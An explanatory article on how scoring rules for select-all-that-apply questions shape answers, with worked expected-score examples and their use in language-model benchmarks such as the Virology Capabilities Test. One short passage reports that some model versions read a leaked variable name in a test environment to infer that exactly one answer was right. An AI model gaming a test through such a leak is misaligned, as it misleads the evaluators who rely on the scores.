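# Scoring rules for select-all-that-apply questions and what they reward in language models

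## What a select-all-that-apply item is and how a score creates incentives

A select-all-that-apply item (select-all item) is a question with several options, where the test-taker must select every right option without knowing how many there are. Medical and nursing schools set such items, pollsters use the same layout in questionnaires, and researchers use it to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The options counted as right are called the key. An answer can be partly right. For example, a test-taker may select two of three right options, or all three and a wrong one. A scoring rule sets how many points each of these answers gets. This affects which answer is best to give, so the rule can change how people and models respond.

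Consider a question for dog owners: which of these foods can poison a dog?

- A: dark chocolate
- B: grapes
- C: macadamia nuts
- D: carrots
- E: plain boiled rice

The key is {A, B, C}. The veterinary review *Household Food Items Toxic to Dogs and Cats* (Cortinovis and Caloni, 2016) describes poisonings by all three. Small changes of wording would change the key or make it unclear. White chocolate contains hardly any theobromine, the stimulant that does most of the harm, so an option that just said "chocolate" would be disputable. The review also found no reported deaths from macadamia nuts, so if the question asked which foods can kill a dog, it would be unclear whether C belonged in the key.

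### Pick-N and multiple true-false

Two other formats look much like a select-all item. In a Pick-N item, the examiner announces the number of right options ("select the three foods that can poison a dog"). *Relation between examinees' true knowledge and examination scores* (Schmidt, Raupach and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of the format, treats this announcement as the feature that sets Pick-N apart from other items with several right options. In a multiple true-false item, the test-taker marks every statement true or false. Any number may be true, including none or all, and the examiner does not say how many.

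Examination software can enforce these differences. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* (Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that prevented students from marking more options than the announced number in a Pick-N item. It warned students who marked fewer but let them continue. In multiple true-false items, students could not skip a statement.

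Select-all and multiple true-false items both ask for a judgement on each option, but a select-all item doesn't always record one. A cross against "carrots" in a true-false grid records a judgement, whereas an empty box beside "carrots" in a select-all list may mean that the test-taker rejected the option, was unsure about it or never considered it. The layout also affects how people answer surveys. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues ran 16 experimental comparisons in two web surveys and a paper survey in 2002 and 2003. In all 16, people endorsed more options, and took longer, when each option needed its own yes or no. The Pew Research Center (2019), a polling organisation, likewise notes that studies have repeatedly found more endorsements under the yes-or-no layout. Survey questions have no answer key, so these results cannot show which layout produces more accurate answers, but they are a reason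 not to compare scores from the two formats directly.

### What a test-taker may write and what it earns

A test has a response mode, which is what the test-taker may write, and a scoring rule, which is what each response earns. People often confuse the two. Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Check The Scoreboard*, take this distinction from educational testing and apply it to language models, where the prompt usually sets the response mode and the metric supplies the scoring rule. They tested 31 models on single-answer questions under six alternative combinations of mode and rule, including one in which the model listed the options it thought were wrong instead of naming the right one. Several of the combinations changed the models' ranking more than rewording the usual prompt did.

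For the dog item, the response mode is a list of letters. Five options allow 2⁵ = 32 selections, including the empty one. If the examiner said that exactly three options were right, only 10 selections would fit. The scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of a selection and a possible answer key. Many rules can be used with the same response mode, but the mode limits what they can reward. For instance, a rule cannot give credit for expressing doubt if the answer sheet has no place to express it.

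### Beliefs, expected score and the best answer

A belief, in what follows, is the probability that a test-taker gives to an option being in the key. Suppose that someone is nearly sure about chocolate, has heard a warning about grapes, is in two minds about macadamia nuts, and doubts that carrots or rice do any harm:

| Option | Belief that it is in the key | Chance of treating it rightly by selecting it | Chance of treating it rightly by leaving it out |
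|---|---|---|---|
| A: dark chocolate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B: grapes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C: macadamia nuts | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| D: carrots | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| E: plain boiled rice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The beliefs add up to 2.35, which is the number of right options the test-taker expects. They would add up to 1 if the question had a single right answer. They are also independent, so learning that grapes are poisonous would not change this person's belief about macadamia nuts. Independence is a simplification, but it means the five beliefs are enough to calculate the probability of each of the 32 possible keys.

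Announcing the number of right options would change these beliefs. If the test-taker learns that exactly three options are right, all keys of other sizes are ruled out, and the remaining probabilities must be scaled up to sum to 1. The belief in C then rises from 0.45 to 0.72, although the test-taker has learned nothing about nuts. The same information helps language models. In *SATA-BENCH*, a set of select-all items for such models (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), announcing the number raised the share of exactly right answers by about 21 percentage points on average across three models.

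The expected score of a selection is the average of what it would earn under each possible key, weighted by the probability of that key:

expected score of S = Σ P(K) × score(S, K), summed over all possible keys K.

The best answer under a scoring rule is the selection with the highest expected score. That selection depends on both the rule and the test-taker's beliefs, so two test-takers with the same beliefs may be right to give different answers under different rules.

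Per-option credit, the easiest case, awards the share of options the test-taker gets right, either by selecting a correct option or by leaving out an incorrect one. Kanzow and colleagues list it as "Partial Scoring 1/n". If the test-taker selects A and B, the chances of being right are 0.9 and 0.7 for those two options, and 0.55, 0.8 and 0.9 for the three left out. These add up to 3.85, so the expected score is 3.85/5 = 0.77.

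No other selection has a higher expected score. Selecting an option with belief p instead of leaving it out changes the expected score by (p − (1 − p))/5 = (2p − 1)/5, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 0.5, the rule's break-even probability. Adding C would lower the expected score to 0.75, and dropping B would lower it to 0.69. An empty selection would have an expected score of 0.53, because most of the options are, by these beliefs, more likely to be wrong than right. Selecting everything would have an expected score of 0.47. The calculation does not require the options to be independent, since the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

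Against the actual key, {A, B} scores 0.8 and {A, B, C} would have scored 1. The test-taker still made the best choice given their beliefs, but more accurate beliefs about macadamia nuts would have led to a better answer.

A given language model may not behave as if it held stable beliefs and maximised its expected score, so what a rule rewards may not predict how the model answers. Balepur and colleagues checked whether models contradicted themselves between response modes, for example by choosing an answer in one and eliminating it in another. Within a model family, smaller models and those without a reasoning step tended to be less consistent.

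### Guessing, hedging, abstention and calibration

Guessing means answering despite doubt. Selecting grapes at a belief of 0.7 is a mild guess, with a 30% chance of being wrong. In the extreme case, a test-taker knows nothing and gives every option a belief of 0.5. Under per-option credit, each of the 32 selections then has an expected score of 0.5, so random answers also average 0.5. Readers should compare a score of 0.6 under this rule with that baseline before taking it as a sign of knowledge.

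Hedging, more narrowly, means selecting an option that one thinks is probably wrong because the rule rewards doing so. For this test-taker, selecting C would be a hedge. Per-option credit slightly discourages it, because selecting C lowers the expected score by 0.02. A rule that counted correct selections and ignored wrong ones would not penalize hedging. The test-taker would then do best by selecting all five foods, including rice, and no one could infer the test-taker's beliefs from that answer.

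Abstention means declining to answer an item, or to judge a single option, under a rule that gives declining its own score. On an ordinary answer sheet, per-option credit treats leaving C unselected as a judgement that C is wrong, so abstaining requires another mark. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, study abstention on whole questions. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. If a "not sure" mark on a single option likewise earned 0.75 of that option's credit, it would be the best response for grapes and macadamia nuts, because the more likely judgement has only a 0.7 chance of being right for grapes and 0.55 for macadamia nuts. A test-taker who used the mark for those two and still judged chocolate, carrots and rice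 would raise the expected score from 0.77 to 0.82 without knowing anything more.

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted events happen. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster gives a set of days the same chance of rain, it should rain on about that share of them. One item cannot show whether a test-taker is calibrated, because an option such as grapes is either in the key or not. Over many items, we can collect all the options that received a belief of 0.7 and check whether about 70% of them were right. If only half were, the test-taker would be overconfident, and the 0.77 worked out above would overstate what such answers earn in practice.

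A test-taker can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which options are right, for example by giving every option a belief of 0.47 on a test where 47% of all options are right. Under per-option credit, this test-taker would select nothing and average 0.53. Selections also reveal little about calibration, since beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 both lead to selecting the option. To distinguish these beliefs, a tester has to ask for the probabilities themselves, ideally under a proper scoring rule, which makes reporting one's true beliefs the best policy.

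### How a rule reaches a language model

Students usually learn the scoring rule from a teacher or from the front page of the exam. The rule can reach a language model by three routes, which can have quite different effects.

The most direct way to make a model respond to a scoring rule is to state the rule in the prompt. Before the dog item, the prompt could explain that the model earns a fifth of a point for each option it correctly selects or leaves unselected. Kalai and colleagues argue for stated rules because penalties that graders apply only at the scoring stage are "invisible to the model". But the model must also apply the rule to its own beliefs. The four frontier models in their study abstained more often as the stated credit for abstaining rose. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found no such response in 12 training snapshots of small open models. With a prompt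 that allowed only an answer or "I abstain", raising the stated credit for abstaining from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Both studies used short factual questions, where the model only chooses whether to answer, whereas in a select-all item it has to weigh every option against the rule.

Developers can also use the score as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many items, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The prompts don't need to mention the scoring rule. If the reward were per-option credit, training would tend to make the model select options like grapes more often and options like macadamia nuts less often. Training a model on a rule can affect it differently from stating the rule in its input. Moon cites earlier work in which a single model that received the penalty for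 errors as an input responded to it only weakly. Models that were each trained for one penalty did better. When the penalty was high, they beat a cut-off applied to confidence from outside the model.

The third route is developers' choice between models. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. They give the example of a simple safeguard: a model answers a factual question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard lowered the share of correct answers from 0.71 to 0.61, but it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule with a one-point penalty for each error. A developer would therefore discard the safeguard if choosing by accuracy but keep it if errors were penalised, even though the prompts mentioned neither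 rule.

If a rule can't influence the answers by any of these routes, it changes only the score. A tester who grades a stored selection of {A, B} can award 0.8 under per-option credit or 0 under exact match, which gives 1 for a selection identical to the key and 0 for anything else. Kanzow and colleagues applied 41 rules to old dental examinations this way, and the average score for the same multiple true-false answers ranged from 0.02 to 0.96. This rescoring is legitimate, but it cannot show how the students would have answered if they had known the rule. Rescoring a language model's stored answers has the same limit. But if a developer uses the rescored results to decide which model to release or build on, the rule begins to influence later models' answers.

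## All-or-nothing scoring

Exact match gives no credit for a partly right selection. Machine-learning researchers choose between the same rules when a program attaches several labels to one text or picture. They call exact match "subset accuracy" and per-option credit the "Hamming score", as *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) explains. With exact match, the examiner does not have to decide what a partly right answer is worth, and the score is easy to explain because it is the percentage of questions answered perfectly. Inferring how much a test-taker knows from that percentage is much harder.

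### The best answer is the most probable key

Under exact match, a selection S earns a point only if the key is S. Every other term in the formula for the expected score is zero, which leaves

expected score of S = P(key = S).

The best answer is therefore the complete key that the test-taker considers most probable. In the dog-food example the beliefs are independent, so the probability of a key is a product of five numbers: the belief for each option in the key, and one minus the belief for each option outside it. The four most probable keys are:

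| Selection | Calculation | Chance of full credit |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.249 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.204 |
| {A} | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.55 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.107 |
| {A, C} | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.087 |

The best answer is chocolate and grapes, the same as under per-option credit. The two rules always agree when beliefs about the options are independent. The chance of full credit is then the product of one factor per option, p if the option is selected and 1 − p if it is left out. The product is largest when every factor is as large as possible, so the break-even probability for selecting an option is again 0.5. Adding macadamia nuts, at a belief of 0.45, would multiply the chance of full credit by 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

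The same answer earns very different amounts, though. Its expected score is 0.77 under per-option credit and 0.249 under exact match.

### When the options depend on each other

In real questions, beliefs about different options are often linked. If the dog item listed raisins as well as grapes, most people would judge both from a single piece of knowledge. Someone might give each a belief of 0.7 and be sure that either both are poisonous or neither is. Selecting both would then have a 0.7 chance of being right on both, compared with 0.49 if the beliefs were independent. The link raises the expected score under exact match but doesn't change it under per-option credit, which depends only on the belief about each option.

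Links between options can also change the best answer. Suppose a question has three options and the test-taker considers only three keys possible: {A} with probability 0.4, {A, B} with 0.3 and {B, C} with 0.3. The probability of being correct is then 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. Under per-option credit, the best answer is {A, B}, with an expected score of 0.67 against 0.60 for {A}. Under exact match, the best answer is {A}, which has a 0.4 chance of full credit against 0.3 for {A, B}, even though the test-taker believes B is probably correct.

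Exact match can favour an option that is probably wrong over one that is probably right. Suppose a test-taker thinks the key is {C} with probability 0.4, {A} with probability 0.3 and {A, B} with probability 0.3. The best answer is {C}, although C has a 0.4 chance of being correct and A has a 0.6 chance. Per-option credit can favour an answer that the test-taker knows can't be the key. If the key is equally likely to be {A, B}, {A, C} or {B, C}, each option has a 2/3 chance of being correct, so the best answer is to select all three.

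*On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) states that applying a cut-off to each label's own probability is optimal for per-option scoring, whether or not the labels are independent. For exact match, the optimal prediction is the most probable combination of labels. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) states that the separate probabilities are not enough to find this combination when the labels depend on each other. According to *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer*, researchers long overlooked the difference between the two rules, and dozens of publications credited better per-option scores to modelling the links between labels, although Dembczyński and colleagues showed in 2012 that the best per-option predictions can ignore those links.

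A tester could ask a language model about each option in a separate prompt and combine the yes-or-no answers. *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2019) describes the equivalent method for labelling programs. This method works well under per-option scoring but ignores the dependencies between options that matter for exact match. The combined answers could therefore miss the most probable answer key even if the model's beliefs about every option are accurate. When a model instead answers the whole question at once and aims for exact match, its selection doesn't reliably show which options it thinks are more likely right than wrong.

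### Chance level and compression

Five options allow 31 non-empty selections, so a blind guess among them has about a 3% chance of being an exact match. The chance is 1 in 15 (7%) with four options and 1 in 1,023 with ten. On an ordinary question with five options and one right answer, a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time. An advantage of exact match is therefore that blind luck can contribute very little to a high score.

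That low chance level depends on the test-taker not knowing how many options are right. If they know that three of five are right, blind guessing succeeds 10% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which this kind of information leaked. A model had to say which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told that the number was always one. Some intermediate versions of the model worked this out from the name of a variable in the test environment, which contained "single_true". Knowing this would cut a guesser's possibilities from 31 to five. The leak was one of OpenAI's reasons for retiring the test.

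At the upper end, exact match is severe. If a model judges each option rightly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets a question with n options entirely right with probability aⁿ:

| Options judged rightly | Exact match, 4 options | Exact match, 5 options | Exact match, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
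| 90% | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A model that is right on 90% of options scores 0.59 on five-option questions. A model with half the error rate, right on 95% of options, scores 0.60 on ten-option questions. A reader who didn't know the number of options would think the two models were equally good. The rule also compresses differences among weak models. On ten-option questions, raising the share of options a model gets right from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 percentage points to its score, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 56. A model that improved steadily would seem to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

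These figures depend on how errors are spread across questions. Suppose again that a model is right on 90% of options in five-option questions, so it makes one error for every two questions. If no question contains more than one error, half of the questions are marked wrong and the score is 0.50. If the model instead gets every option wrong on a tenth of the questions and none wrong on the rest, it scores 0.90. The same share of correct judgements can produce any exact-match score between 0.50 and 0.90.

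A score of zero is also a poor guide to how wrong a particular answer was. For the dog item, {A, B} omits one poisonous food, while {D, E} omits all three and wrongly includes carrots and rice. Both score 0, as does a blank. Because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, guessing can never lower the score, and the break-even probability for answering is zero. Someone with a 3% chance of being right should answer, and a wrong guess will get the same score as a firmly held mistake. Changing this incentive requires a penalty for errors or some credit for blanks, which later sections cover.

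### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a prominent use of exact match in AI safety because developers cite it when deciding how strictly to safeguard a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety published it in 2025. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, 221 of them with an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

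SecureBio wanted to get away from exam-style multiple-choice tests, which mostly measure whether a model can retrieve facts. The VCT asks for the kind of judgement a laboratory colleague might give. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai describes the task as deciding which of several factors matter in a given scenario. A select-all format suits such a problem because it may have more than one cause. OpenAI reports in the system card for its GPT-5.6 models (2026) that each question has four to ten statements and that an answer receives credit "only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones". A blind guess therefore succeeds at most 7% of the time, and far less often on the longer questions.

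Testers can also pose the questions without options, but scores from the two formats should not be compared. Results from ProtocolQA, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, suggest how large the difference can be. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 78% on the multiple-choice version and human experts averaged 79%. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require a short written answer. On these, the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%. Different experts took the two versions, so the size of the drop is approximate, but removing the options evidently made the test much harder for both models and experts.

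For the human baseline, 36 virologists with internet access answered VCT questions chosen to match their own specialities, and averaged 22.1%. In 2025, o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

These percentiles compare the model with each expert on that expert's questions, and some experts presumably had harder questions than others. A higher overall score therefore doesn't always mean a higher percentile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% overall and ranked at the 75th percentile, while an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%.

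The virologists' average of 22.1% looks low for experts in their own field largely because of the all-or-nothing rule. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, an expert who judged 74% of statements correctly would score 22.1%, and o3's score of 43.8% would correspond to judging 85% correctly. The real figures will differ because the number of statements varies and errors probably cluster. Still, o3 scored twice as high as the experts under exact match, while its lead in statements judged correctly was perhaps 11 percentage points.

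### Results from 2026

Models released since then have passed 50%. The table combines developers' own tests with SecureBio's.

| Model | Who ran the test | Who reported the score | VCT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | SecureBio | SecureBio | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | OpenAI | 53.5% |
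| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | OpenAI | 55.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | OpenAI | 57.8% |

GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who had taken the test, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol did too. The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in early 2024.

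The order of the models near the top is less certain. On 322 questions marked right or wrong, a score of about 55% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but the gap between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview is only about three questions. Test conditions also differ. OpenAI used 350 questions from SecureBio instead of the 322 in the published test, which may help explain why its score for GPT-5.6 Sol is 2 points higher than SecureBio's.

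Refusals also complicate scoring, because under plain exact match a model that declines to answer earns 0, just as it would for a wrong answer. The score for GPT-6 Astra is "refusal-corrected", meaning that it leaves out the questions the model refused. On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Counting the refusals as errors would have kept Opus 4's score below 10% and greatly understated its knowledge. The corrected score can also mislead, because the few questions a model answers may be unusually easy. Testers should report the refusal rate with either score.

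A drop in the score can also be hard to interpret. In OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in biology matched or beat the original on every biological and chemical risk evaluation except the select-all virology test. OpenAI points out that it had not trained the model specifically on virology. But the model might also have become slightly more or less likely to select doubtful statements, which could make many answers wrong without any loss of knowledge. Counting wrong selections and omissions could separate these explanations, which an all-or-nothing score can't do.

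### What the percentage shows about dangerous knowledge

Developers use the expert scores to decide when a result is worrying. Anthropic calls a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile. Every model in the table scores far above both thresholds, so crossing them no longer distinguishes one new model from another.

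A high score shows that a model can find the complete expert-approved answer more often than individual specialists can. The model may not judge more statements correctly, however, because exact-match scores are higher when errors cluster on a few questions than when they are spread across many. On five-statement questions, an expert who is right on 80% of statements, with independent errors, scores 0.33. A model that is right on only 75% could score 0.75 if all its errors fell on the same quarter of the questions. Per-statement results for both groups would show which judges more statements correctly.

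Sources disagree on how much this ability would help someone cause harm. AI Frontiers considers the VCT a reasonable proxy for useful virology skill, which people could use for good or ill. SecureBio stresses that the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", since the questions cover standard methods and leave out material SecureBio judged too hazardous. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider the VCT more informative than two other common biology benchmarks because it tests practical know-how. They regard a low score on such benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score as ambiguous, because a written test does not measure physical skill or access to a laboratory.

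Exact match weakens the reassuring half of that argument. A model could judge 80% of statements correctly and still score only 0.11 on ten-statement questions. Mostly correct advice may still help someone who can try several suggestions or ask again when one fails. The VCT does not measure this because it covers only single-turn exchanges, which Cai describes as a limitation. Exact match makes more sense when one bad step would ruin the whole procedure, because an answer with a single error may then be useless. For troubleshooting advice, a low exact-match score is weak evidence of safety unless the per-option score is also low.

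Exact-match scores are sensitive to errors in the answer key. Each VCT key represents the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio saw some cases in which models consistently disagreed with it. A model that disagrees with the key on one statement gets no credit for the question. If 2% of statements had the wrong answer in the key, independently of each other, a flawless test-taker would be marked wrong on about 10% of five-statement questions and 18% of ten-statement ones. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may come from the key, so testers should recheck questions on which several strong models give the same answer and the key differs.

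### Default grading in evaluation software

Many testers will encounter exact match as a software setting. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is set up for one right answer per multiple-choice question by default. For select-all items, the tester must turn on the `multiple_correct` option. Inspect then prompts the model for one or more answers and, according to the *Solvers* page of UK AISI's documentation, marks a response correct "only if each of these answers are provided".

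That wording rules out credit for an incomplete selection, but it leaves open what happens if the model selects all the right options and a wrong one as well. If extra selections weren't penalized, a model could get full marks by selecting everything. A tester can check this by grading a made-up answer that contains all the right options and one wrong one. Testers who write their own prompt template also need to ask for several answers in it, since `multiple_correct` has no effect on a custom template.

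The standard multiple-choice grading in other tools doesn't support select-all items. LatticeFlow AI's *String Equality (Multiple Choice)* describes a scorer that compares the first character of the model's output with a single correct letter. A tester would need a different scorer to check the whole selection for the dog item.

UK AISI explains that a custom scorer in the Inspect software can return several named scores for the same response. A tester could record exact match, wrong selections and omissions together, without extra model calls, and keep the information needed to award partial credit.

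## Partial credit for a partly right selection

Partial-credit rules distinguish between answers that exact match would all score as zero. They differ in how many points they give for a right option and deduct for a wrong one, and educational testers have never agreed on one rule. *The Comparison of Methods in Multiple Response Item Type Scoring* (Doğan and Karakaya, 2025) compares eight methods and cites the lack of an agreed, practical rule as one reason select-all items are less common than other formats.

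In the table below, "hits" are the options in both the selection and the key. The last three columns show the score each rule gives, using the actual key {A, B, C}, to an answer that leaves out macadamia nuts, one that adds carrots and one that selects every option.

| Rule | Score | {A, B} | {A, B, C, D} | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-option credit | options treated rightly ÷ all options | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
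| Exact match | 1 if the selection equals the key, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share found | hits ÷ size of key | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Jaccard index | hits ÷ options in either set | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × hits ÷ (size of selection + size of key) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Share found, zero after an error | share found if nothing selected is wrong, otherwise 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Half credit, zero after an error | 1 if complete, 0.5 if incomplete with nothing wrong, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

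The test-taker has to answer before seeing the key. With the beliefs used so far (0.9 for chocolate, 0.7 for grapes, 0.45 for macadamia nuts, 0.2 for carrots and 0.1 for rice), the expected scores are:

| Rule | {A} | {A, B} | {A, B, C} | All five | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-option credit | 0.690 | 0.770 | 0.750 | 0.470 | {A, B} |
| Exact match | 0.107 | 0.249 | 0.204 | 0.006 | {A, B} |
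| Share found | 0.426 | 0.718 | 0.886 | 0.988 | all five |
| Jaccard index | 0.426 | 0.620 | 0.633 | 0.470 | {A, B, C} |
| F1 | 0.557 | 0.729 | 0.746 | 0.619 | {A, B, C} |
| Share found, zero after an error | 0.426 | 0.488 | 0.263 | 0.006 | {A, B} |
| Half credit, zero after an error | 0.503 | 0.440 | 0.244 | 0.006 | {A} |

The same person, knowing the same things, should give four different answers depending on the rule.

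### Credit for right options only

The most generous rule awards the share of the correct options that the test-taker selected, which machine-learning researchers call recall. A wrong selection loses no points, so the break-even probability is zero, and selecting all five foods earns full marks unless none of them is poisonous.

Testers who use this rule therefore tend to limit it. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) describes a test on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. If a question has n right answers and the model identifies k of them, it earns k/n. The model is penalized only if it lists more than n answers, so a wrong answer within that limit brings no extra penalty.

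The Ripkey algorithm, one of the methods that Doğan and Karakaya list, is harsher and gives zero to anyone who marks more options than the key contains. On the dog item, the best answer under this rule is {A, B}, with an expected score of 0.583, because a third selection would reduce the score to zero if only two foods were poisonous. The rule works less well if the test-taker knows the size of the key, because someone who knew that three foods were poisonous would always select three, however unsure they were about the third.

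### Jaccard index and F1

Jaccard and F1 both penalize wrong selections, since each one increases the denominator, but the penalty is mild. When the key has three options, leaving one out lowers F1 to 0.80 and Jaccard to 0.67, while selecting all three plus a wrong one lowers them only to 0.86 and 0.75. Per-option credit penalizes the two mistakes equally.

This difference makes hedging worthwhile. The test-taker thinks macadamia nuts are more likely harmless than poisonous, yet selecting them raises the expected score by 0.013 under Jaccard and 0.017 under F1. Given the other four beliefs, selecting the nuts raises the expected score whenever the test-taker's probability that they are poisonous is above 0.425 under Jaccard or 0.409 under F1.

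F1 and the Jaccard index always agree on which of two answers to the same question is closer to the key, because F1 equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index. They can still disagree about which answer has the highest expected score, because averaging over possible keys can change the order. If a model gives the nuts a 0.42 probability of being in the key, selecting them would raise its expected score under F1 but not under Jaccard.

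The gap is wider when the test-taker knows that only one option is right. Suppose they assign three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under Jaccard, the best answer is the first option alone, with an expected score of 0.5 against 0.4 for the first two. Under F1, selecting the first two has a higher expected score than selecting the first alone, 0.53 against 0.5, even though the test-taker knows that at least one of the two is wrong.

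### Why the F1 cut-off lies below one half

Suppose that a tester adds up the hits, selections and right options over a whole test and computes a single F1 from the totals:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (number selected + number right).

Selecting one more option with belief p adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. Adding to the top and bottom of a fraction raises it when the ratio of the two additions is higher than the fraction itself. Selecting the option therefore pays when 2p is greater than F1, or

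p > F1/2.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that the optimal probability cut-off for selecting an option is half the best F1 the model can achieve. Since F1 never exceeds 1, the cut-off never exceeds 0.5. It also falls as the model gets worse, so less knowledgeable models gain more from hedging. A model whose best achievable F1 is 0.9 should select options with a probability above 0.45, while one whose best is 0.5 should select those above 0.25.

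The same reasoning applies to the Jaccard score, J. Selecting another option adds p to the expected hits and 1 − p to the expected number of options in either set, so it raises the score when p/(1 − p) is greater than J. The cut-off is therefore J/(1 + J), which is again half of F1.

The result requires calibrated probabilities and a score computed from totals over many judgements. An overconfident model that applied the formula to its stated beliefs would select the wrong options. Lipton and colleagues state a version for the expected F1 of a single set of labels, but it is only approximate on a short item. Half of the best expected F1 for the dog item is 0.37, whereas the exact break-even for macadamia nuts is 0.41. If an item has two options and the test-taker is certain that the first is right, the break-even for the second is exactly 0.5.

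*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that selecting every option whose true probability is above a well-chosen cut-off gives the highest possible F1 over a whole population. A confidence score that ranks the options in the same order works equally well, even if its values are not probabilities. A developer could then tune a cut-off on questions whose correct answers are known.

Most select-all tests instead score each question and average the results. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* explains that if beliefs about the options are independent, the best answer under F1 still consists of the options with the highest beliefs, so only the number to select has to be worked out. For the dog item, that leaves six candidate answers to check instead of 32. Without independence, the best answer can include an option while leaving out a more probable one. The paper gives an example with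 12 options in which the first has a probability of 0.39 and the second 0.40, yet the best answer is the first alone. When the first option is right, it is the whole key, while the second is right only as part of one of two longer keys.

Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, leave open whether the best answer under either rule has a closed formula. A test-taker with explicit beliefs about a few options hardly needs one, since a computer can try every selection. A more important problem is that a good answer under one rule may be a poor one under another. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* calculates the worst cases. Someone who answers to maximize per-option credit can lose up to 0.5 in expected F1, and on a five-option item, someone who answers to maximize the chance of an exact match can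 lose up to 0.70. On the dog item, the loss is only 0.017.

Two details of the calculation can change a reported F1 or Jaccard score. The first is whether the score is averaged over questions or computed from totals across all of them. If a model answers a question with one right option perfectly and leaves a question with six right options blank, its average F1 is 0.5, but its F1 from the totals is 0.25. The second is how to score a blank answer to a question with no right options, since both formulas then give 0 divided by 0. Dembczyński and colleagues count this as a perfect Jaccard score, whereas *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers*, largely by the same researchers, counts it as zero. A test with many "none of these" questions could give very different results under the two conventions.

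### Zero after a wrong selection

Some testers want to give credit for incomplete knowledge but not for guesses. *SPM-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on scanning probe microscopy, scores an answer by the fraction of the correct options it includes, but gives zero if any selected option is wrong. The paper describes the aim as "Encourage Conservatism, Punish Errors".

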